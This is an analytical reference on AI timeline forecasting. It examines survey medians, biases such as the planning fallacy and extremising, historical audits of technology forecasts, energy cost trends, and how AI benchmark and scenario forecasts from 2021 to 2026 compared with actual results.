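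### Resistance to striking claims

None of these experiments isolates a burden-of-proof motive. The participants were judging bags, decks and basketball games, and had no reason to find either answer wild or embarrassing. To isolate it, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same prior and the same evidence, describe the claim as revolutionary to only one group, and see whether that group revised its beliefs less. Asking people for both a private and a published forecast would also show whether they adjust for an audience.

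Some of the data does bear on whether people count a low prior twice. In a second experiment, Augenblick and colleagues varied the prior probability of the green deck between a half, a third and a quarter. They then estimated the weight $\alpha$ that people give to the prior in

$$\text{log posterior odds}=\alpha\times\text{log prior odds}+\text{perceived strength of evidence}.$$

Correct reasoning gives $\alpha=1$, and counting the prior twice gives $\alpha=2$. The estimate was 0.98, so if anything people gave the prior slightly too little weight. Phillips and Edwards had also found that the prior did not affect how cautious people were. A claim with a prior of one quarter is not extraordinary, though, and people may behave differently when a claim starts at 1% and their reputation depends on the answer.

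### Averages that sit too close to 50%

Groups of forecasters have a related problem. Jonathan Baron and colleagues, in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), found that averaged forecasts match events better after a correction that pushes them away from 50%. One common form of the correction, called extremising, raises the odds to a power $a$ greater than 1:

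$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^a.$$

Their first reason is that noise near the ends of the scale is lopsided, which pulls the average towards the middle but doesn't affect the median. The second reason affects the median too. Each forecaster knows she is missing some information and so gives a less extreme forecast, but the group as a whole is missing less. If three people start at 50% and each has separate evidence that justifies 70%, the pooled evidence justifies 93%, but if all three read the same report, it justifies only 70%. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), by Ville Satopää and colleagues, tested an extremising formula on more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events and found that it beat several standard ways of combining forecasts.

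Extremising every probability in a timeline forecast doesn't move the median, since 50% stays at 50%, so it doesn't support earlier AI dates. The invented forecast at the start of this reference gave 24% by the end of 2030, 50% by 2036 and 70% by 2045. With $a=2$, the 24% falls to 9% and the 70% rises to 84%. Extremising therefore narrows the forecast, which is the opposite of widening it out of modesty.

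It is doubtful that AI forecasts should be adjusted this way. AI forecasters read many of the same papers, so each holds back less than the formula assumes. Pushing forecasts away from 50% also assumes that everyone started there. Suppose three people share a prior of 1%, and separate evidence of equal strength takes each of them to 5%. Each likelihood ratio is 5.2, and the three multiply to about 141, so their combined evidence justifies about 59%. The formula with $a=3$ would instead cube the odds of their 5% forecast, which gives about one chance in 7,000. For a claim with a low prior, the correction should push forecasts away from that prior, but AI forecasters disagree about which prior to use.

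### Plans that overrun

The best experimental support for later dates comes from studies of people predicting when they will finish their own work. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took about 55. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 49 days.

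When the researchers asked people to think aloud while predicting, they talked mostly about their plans for the task and seldom about how long similar tasks had taken them before. Reminding people of past tasks did not remove the bias, but it disappeared when the researchers also had them connect those experiences to the current task. People predicting when somebody else would finish drew more on the past and tended to predict a date that was too late.

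That last result limits how far the experiments apply to AI forecasts. Executives who announce when their own company will build a system are, like the students, predicting their own work, and a reader has good reason to add time to their dates. But most published timeline forecasts come from outsiders, and outsiders in these experiments overestimated how long the work would take. An outsider who adds up imagined steps can still underestimate the time, but one who extends a trend is already using past durations, which is the correction that worked in the experiments.

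### Every task or every occupation

Timeline forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, and surveys of AI researchers have measured by how much. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covers 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research group that has run these surveys since 2016, assigned different wordings at random, so differences between the groups' answers come from the wording rather than from who answered.

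Some respondents got fixed years and gave the probability of the milestone by each one, while others got fixed probabilities and gave the year for each. Both formats measure the same curve of probability over time, but the fixed-years format tends to produce later dates. This is plausibly because people who find the idea wild are likely to answer "what is the chance within ten years?" with a small number, while "in what year does the chance reach 50%?" presupposes that it will reach 50%. AI Impacts combined the two by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves.

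A second random split made a far larger difference. One group forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other forecast when all occupations would be fully automatable. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second milestone can't come after the first, but the combined forecasts put it decades later.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
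|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This is a real case of the problem in the invented example of one forecast under two descriptions. The researchers' forecast can't be both 2042 and 2098, and anyone who calls the later date cautious is choosing a wording as much as a forecast. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the newest survey, reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large but thinks differences in definition and wording contribute. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of whole jobs, including the trust and responsibility involved, while "task" makes them think of something they could hand to a machine today.

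Changes over time are easier to interpret than either date, because AI Impacts kept its questions nearly identical. Between the last two surveys, the time until the 50% date fell 25% for tasks, from 24 years to 18, and 20% for occupations, from 93 years to 74. Researchers given either wording therefore shortened their forecasts by a similar proportion.

### The latest medians and their conditions

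| Survey | Who answered | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same survey | Every occupation automatable | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
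| AI Futures Project, 2025 | People who took its forecasting survey | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |

The AI Impacts figures appeared only in September 2026, when the answers were more than eighteen months old. According to Portfolio, about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and those at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts drew on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that the question about tasks sets a very high standard because it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks. But it concerns feasibility, not adoption, and in 2023 respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption excludes wars and other disasters that could cause a delay, so an all-things-considered forecast from the same people might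 be somewhat later.

The Forecasting Research Institute sets different conditions for its panel's AGI forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and be able to outperform a very good professional (90th percentile) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panellists forecast when most of them will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

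The dates also assume that the agreement comes before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Given that, experts put 25% on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 and 75% on 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition:

$$0.8\times25\%=20\%,\qquad0.8\times50\%=40\%,\qquad0.8\times75\%=60\%.$$

The chance therefore passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises steadily. This is approximate because the median answers may not match any one panellist's views. A headline that quotes 2050 without its condition makes the experts' forecast sound about seven years earlier than it is.

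The panel's superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier date than the experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament. The tournament was about geopolitics, so a high ranking is evidence of general forecasting skill, not of knowledge about AI. Their similar date gives no sign that the experts are unusually excited about their own field.

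The much earlier date of 2030 comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which calls its 2025 survey respondents' timelines "fairly aggressive". Readers who choose to take a survey from a group known for early forecasts are likely to expect early dates themselves. The survey's milestone is also easier than AI Impacts' in one respect, because it leaves out physical work.

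Under a looser definition, some researchers think that AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those who answered, 22% said that it exists now, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but the definition alone could account for much of the difference from the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050, because a system can match a well-trained person across a wide range of tasks and still perform worse than the best professionals in most occupations.

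## Were past technology forecasts too early or too late?

If earlier technologies usually arrived later than people forecast, an AI forecaster has a reason to push back her own date even if she can't find a flaw in her model. Here "usually" has to mean more than half the time. Even an unbiased forecaster's median dates are too early about half the time, so a good record still contains many failed predictions.

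### Four audits of old forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of experts grade the list (*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, 2002). Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues checked forecasts that gave a year for a particular event (*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, 2013). Mullins, a co-author of that paper, did the same for forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from technology to population (*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, 2018). Kott and Perconti graded predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 (*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, 2018).

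| Audit | Forecasts checked | What counted as correct | Share correct | Timing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight judges on average called it a good prediction that had come true | About 45% | Rule catches only forecasts that were too early |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Event came within 30% of the forecast period, on either side | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | As often too early as too late |
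| Mullins | 435 long-term forecasts | The same 30% rule | 35% | As often too early as too late |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | The technology existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% | Rule catches only forecasts that were too early |

The hit rates are not comparable because the scoring rules differ too much. If someone forecast in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, the forecast would get full marks under Kott and Perconti's rule. It would fail under the 30% rule, which allows an error of about seven years either way, because the predicted date was too late. Kott and Perconti also set a low bar for existence, requiring only a tested prototype in any developed country, and they removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made" before grading.

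Kahn and Wiener's 45% looks bad because of how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers some kinder readings of that remark and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. Suppose they gave each innovation a 90% chance. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, their average penalty is

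$$0.45\times0.11+0.55\times2.30\approx1.31,$$

which is nearly twice the 0.69 they would have got by saying "I don't know" to everything. A second grader, the futurist Andy Hines, was hardly kinder. He found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

If Kahn and Wiener had meant 2000 as their median date for each innovation, though, 45% arriving by then would be an almost perfect result. The list is therefore a reason to correct a forecaster's dates a lot if they say "very likely by 2000", but hardly at all if they say "as likely as not by 2000". Most AI forecasters now publish medians, so the failures on Kahn and Wiener's list don't simply carry over to their forecasts.

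### Computers did better than everything else

About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication came true, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright's judges gave high marks to "pervasive business use of computers" and low ones to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Part of their gap comes from how they built their list. Their sources disagreed about whether laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would exist by 2020, and the list includes both predictions, so some of those statements had to fail. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but they could not explain why from their data.

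Albright suggested that steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had made computing easier to predict. But a steady trend doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more change than came. Electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little.

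AI is a computing technology, so these results count somewhat against adjusting AI forecasts towards later dates by default. But they count for less because many of the successes in computing were cheaper or more widespread versions of things that existed in 1967. Transformative AI requires machines to do things that no machine has done, and much of the work that would transform an economy is physical, so a forecaster could reasonably place transformative AI partly in each group.

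### The events that never happened

The finding that forecasts are too late as often as they are too early is the best evidence in these audits against a standing correction. But it leaves out many of the events in Mullins's sample, because they never happened and a forecast's timing error can't be calculated until the event occurs.

Mullins used 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, and 236 of them were about events that had happened. On average, those events came about one year sooner than forecast. Mullins dropped twelve forecasts that had missed by more than 23 years before calculating this average. The report's description implies that all twelve events came late. If so, including them would turn the average into a slight delay. The other 187 forecasts were about events that had not happened by the time of the audit, so their timing errors could not be calculated.

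If about half of the 236 events that happened came on time or early, they make up about 118 of the 423 forecasts, or 28%. The other 72% came late or not at all. That figure overstates the case for later dates, because many of the 187 forecasts that did not come true were about things like population or economic growth, and a growth rate that a country failed to reach isn't a late event. But a forecast of when a technology will arrive has to allow for the chance that it won't arrive by the predicted date.

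Mullins's expert forecasts show how the two kinds of error can occur together. Nearly all of them come from a 1964 study by the research organisation RAND. Of the 58 in the analysis, 19 described events that later happened, on average about six years sooner than the experts had expected. The other 39 had not happened. (Some of the early arrivals may be misreadings. One forecast said that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, and the bazooka dates from 1942.)

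Adding a fixed delay to every date would have made the RAND forecasts less accurate for the events that happened, and wouldn't have helped with events that still hadn't happened half a century later. Those experts should have given more probability to "very late or never" while keeping, or even raising, the probability of early arrival. Mixing a model with a sceptical forecast has roughly that effect.

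The 30% rule also allows larger errors for longer forecasts, from three years either side of a ten-year forecast to nine years either side of a thirty-year one. Mullins found hit rates of about a third at every range, from 34% for forecasts ten years ahead to 36% for those more than twenty years ahead. These similar hit rates mean that the typical error, in years, grows roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast.

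### Energy costs fell faster than forecast

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts of energy technology costs with those of simple trend models. For six technologies that had both expert forecasts and cost data, they checked forecasts starting from various past years against actual costs in 2019.

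Their models used two rules. Wright's law says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. If $x$ is total production and $c$ is cost,

$$c=c_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b},$$

so with $b=0.32$ each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Moore's law, in the general form that forecasters use, says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two rules give the same forecast if production grows at a constant rate.

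The models' medians were closer to the 2019 costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained the true value more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because government policy, public attitudes and markets changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data did not reflect.

A forecaster who had extended these trends and then moved her dates later to be careful would have made an existing error larger. This is the clearest case in the record against conservative adjustment, but it is only one case. Laura Diaz Anadon, a co-author of the paper, warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covered a single period and a set of related technologies. If the same policies made several of those technologies cheaper, the underestimates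 are much weaker evidence than they appear.

Official projections of solar power had the same fault on a larger scale. For years the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency, whose outlook many governments use for planning, showed yearly solar installations levelling off while actual installations kept rising. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* gives one reason: modellers often calculate the best path under fixed technical and policy conditions, and readers then take it for the most likely future. Another reason is that modellers assume costs that are too high. *Clean technology cost projections*, a data set for energy modellers, notes that many projections remain too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

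These two mistakes reinforce each other. In an invented example, each doubling of production cuts the cost of solar panels by 20%, and an agency expects production to double every four years. It therefore forecasts two and a half doublings over ten years and a 43% fall in cost. If production actually doubles every two years, there are five doublings and the cost falls by 67%. Because panels are cheaper than the agency assumed, people buy more of them, and production grows faster still. AI could have a similar loop if AI systems speed up AI research, and a model without that loop would tend to predict transformative AI too late.

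Way and colleagues (2022) estimated the cost of future energy systems using forecasting methods they had validated on past data. They concluded that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars, and that energy models should give more weight to cheap renewables. It is too early to score most of these forecasts.

Trend models are less helpful for young technologies because there is little history to fit. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. Even with the same learning rate, projections differ substantially depending on whether modellers assume that all manufacturers learn from each other's production or that each region learns separately. AI forecasters make a similar choice when they decide whether a trend will continue at its present rate or speed up.

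In 2021 Quartz reported that solar panel costs had fallen faster than experts forecast, but that adoption of renewables had lagged behind, partly because of politics and opposition from established energy companies. This matters for forecasts of transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the world. AI abilities could arrive sooner than forecasters expect and still take longer than they expect to change the economy.

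### Fusion, driverless cars and early AI

Fusion power is the usual example of a technology that people forecast too early. In his opening address to a 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Seventy-one years later, no fusion plant sells electricity.

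Forecasts about driverless cars are harder to score. In 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service, in high volume, by 2021. It didn't, and in 2022 Argo AI, the company Ford had backed to build the technology, shut down. But Waymo had been carrying members of the public around part of Phoenix with nobody at the wheel since 2020, so "driverless cars by 2021" was correct by Kott and Perconti's rule. Ford's promise failed because Ford was forecasting its own project, where the planning fallacy applies, and because it promised a large business and not just a working car.

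Predictions about AI have erred in both directions, though the best-known ones were too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A forecast about the board game Go was too late. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take perhaps ten more years for a computer to beat a top player, but it took only two.

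In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found that many put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the prediction was made, and that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. A date that is always about twenty years away probably doesn't depend much on evidence. This is a good reason to give little weight to unsupported guesses, but a weaker reason to discount a forecast that follows from stated assumptions, which other people can check.

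Many of the early failures also come from the wave of optimism that Karnofsky pointed to, when AI was a small field whose leaders knew each other well. A few dozen failed predictions from that group are closer to one shared mistake than to a few dozen independent ones.

Until human-level AI arrives, the only forecasts of its arrival date that can be proved wrong are those that were too early. Suppose that in 1990 one person predicted it for 2010 and another for 2150. The first forecast has already proved too early. If human-level AI arrives in 2040, the first will have been wrong by 30 years and the second by 110, but nobody can show that the second was too late before then. The record of failed AGI predictions would therefore look one-sided even if forecasters had no bias.

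### Forecasts that nobody can score

Another of the 1964 RAND forecasts was that automation would advance by 2000 from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that whether this came true depends on what counts as such a machine. It did if a machine only has to do well on IQ tests or beat people at chess, but not if it must be generally intelligent. The RAND study also forecast a central store of information with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

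Muehlhauser looked for good studies of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and commissioned Mullins's audit when he couldn't find one. He concluded that it is hard to learn much from any of these studies. Old forecasts are vague and rarely come with probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether a failed forecast was made confidently or offered as an unlikely possibility. There is usually no simple baseline to compare them with, so a high hit rate may just mean that the questions were easy. He isn't convinced by Mullins's comparison with random guessing, in which a guess succeeds 21% of the time.

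He also complains that people argue about long-range forecasting by listing examples, with believers citing forecasts that look prescient and skeptics citing embarrassing ones. Both sides draw on the forecasts people remember, which tend to be the extreme ones. Auditing whole documents avoids some of this bias, but someone still has to choose the documents, and Kott and Perconti's sources include a thriller by an army intelligence officer.

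A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend as much on who grades the forecasts as on which forecasts are graded. According to Hines, the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right and only 3% were wrong. Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded several futurists, puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. The two figures may not cover the same predictions, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. Luu attributes Kurzweil's errors partly to his heavy reliance on exponential trends continuing and partly to a habit of stretching the facts in his own favour. So extending trends, which worked fairly well for energy costs, can fail badly when the forecaster moves from a trend in a measurable quantity to a claim about how people will live.

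Evidence on expert technology forecasts supports widening a forecast's range in both directions more clearly than it supports moving its median. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts are often seriously overconfident, with the true value falling outside their stated range too often. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for costs in 2030 as well.

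*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way to forecast a technology's costs using expert judgment. Experts can reliably judge how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, so researchers ask them about both and then use the rate of cost decline from technologies rated similarly. Sievert and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on solar and wind power in 2024, and 83 to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs.

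### Reluctance to sound extreme

In the climate science study discussed earlier, Brysse and colleagues call the habit of understatement "erring on the side of least drama". If AI researchers share this habit, their published dates are already too late, and moving them later to be conservative would repeat an adjustment the researchers had made without saying so.

Fear of ridicule might make experts' forecasts too conservative. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that much. An 80% fall over ten years is about 15% a year, which sounds much less extreme. An expert who lowers the forecast to a more respectable 50% is in effect predicting that the cost will take ten years to halve, when at 15% a year it would halve in a little over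 four.

Gambhir's remark suggests that fear of ridicule could lead forecasters to underestimate progress, and Meng and colleagues' results show errors in that direction. But fear of ridicule can't explain why their trend models also underestimated progress. At least some of the error must have had another cause, such as the policy changes that Meng and colleagues suggest.

The climate evidence for the hypothesis is also thin. Brysse and colleagues argue from selected cases, and a different selection could point the other way. Mullins's audit includes fifteen forecasts from the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, chosen without this question in mind. In one group of eight, six of the forecast events had happened, between six years earlier and seven years later than forecast, and on average half a year earlier. Six events are too few to settle much, but they show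 no sign of consistent understatement.

There is also little reason to expect everyone who forecasts AI to share this habit. An academic may lose standing by giving a date that sounds silly, while the head of an AI company may attract investors with the same date. A single correction for the whole field would be wrong for one group or the other, so a reader who wants to correct for these pressures needs to know who made the forecast.

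*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) comes closest to testing the burden of proof. Wise compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change.

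If forecasters should strongly favor no change by default, the predictions of no change in Wise's study should have been more accurate. But the study somewhat understates how often the default is right, because people seldom predict that something will stay the same unless change already looks possible. Nobody in 1900 wrote down the thousands of obvious predictions of no change that would have come true. Wise's result therefore applies to contested questions, where somebody had already made a case for change, and the date of transformative AI is such a question.

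## AI forecasts checked against what happened, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, forecasters have made many numerical predictions about AI that could be checked within a few years. Their forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. But AI has mostly advanced more slowly than the boldest scenarios projected or its developers promised.

### Test scores that rose faster than expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per question. One benchmark, MATH, consists of competition problems, of which the best system at the time solved 6.9%. Another, MMLU, contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. *AI forecasting one year in*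 (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had not expected scores on MATH to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprising. The 50.3% result came out on the date the forecast was for. The record a day earlier was about 7%, which would have made the same forecast look slightly too high.

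Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which might explain why the result fell so far outside their range. But Lifland, who took part, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit. Its members placed 50.3% at around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, four years after that score was actually reached. They therefore gave roughly a one in four chance of a higher score by 2026.

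Forecasters adjusted quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and later scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). He had slightly overestimated MATH, which reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his distribution, and slightly underestimated MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right this time but again put MMLU much too low. Raising Steinhardt's MATH forecast in response to the 2022 surprise would have made it less accurate.

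The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested a larger group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022, and 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025. The table gives the probabilities participants assigned to results AI later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

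| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so they are not independent evidence for the experts' view of AI. Multiplying the four ratios of expert to superforecaster figures gives about 65, but the true ratio is much smaller because of this dependence. Steinhardt's contest also included MATH, so using both sets of forecasts as evidence partly counts the same surprise twice.

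The superforecasters' median date for the olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, ten and five years too late. The medal is weaker evidence of AI's progress than those gaps suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that Google's and OpenAI's systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. A harder paper that year would have delayed the medal, but the delay would have had to be much longer to make the 2035 median accurate.

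The same forecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. Experts expected $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. The actual figures were $7.50 and 0.01 million tonnes. So a general reluctance to predict change can't explain why their AI forecasts were too low.

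Across all the resolved questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The participants' median forecast did much better than a typical individual's, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

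### The same error in 2026

The institute's expert panel has since made similar mistakes. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

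A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks could partly reflect luck. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one system does so rises when many are tested. The leading models before GPT-5.2 had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI had already solved. The forecast was still too low, though probably by less than the headline figures suggest.

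In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR, the non-profit organisation that measures time horizons, published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

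That result exceeded only the public's forecast, but the experts had assumed a marked slowdown. Their forecast implied growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, or about 1.2 doublings, over the rest of the year, which is a doubling time of about seven months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published that April, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. At those rates, the trend would have reached between 5.5 and 6.4 hours over the same period.

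### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI trends, surveyed 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group might be expected to overestimate AI test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group's median forecasts with the results.

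| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
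| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Only one of the five benchmark forecasts was too high, possibly because the benchmark had faulty problems. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but scores reached only 80%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to that level, but in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark, so an AI system that solved everything correctly might have scored only about 84%, below the forecast.

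The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. The real starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, made the same two errors as the group, on SWE-bench and revenue. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she judged that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Her next forecasts of AI ability were too low. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the same blog, she wrote that by early March her forecast of the 50% time horizon for 2026 already looked clearly too conservative.

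### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the most thoroughly checked of the fast scenarios because it contains many dates and numbers. In the AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026), Lifland said that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. By publication in April 2025, their medians were later, so they expected events to happen later than in the scenario.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares how far each measure moved with how far the AI 2027 scenario predicted it would move. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Averaging by category, the paper estimates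 that overall progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace.

If everything moves at a fraction $r$ of the scenario's pace from its publication date $t_0$, an event that the scenario puts at date $t$ arrives at

$$t'=t_0+\frac{t-t_0}{r}.$$

In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, a period that starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. At the slower pace, the start moves to $21/0.65\approx32$ months after publication, or the end of 2027, and the end moves to $33/0.65\approx51$ months, or mid-2029. The start slips by 11 months and the end by 18, because a slower pace delays later events more. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

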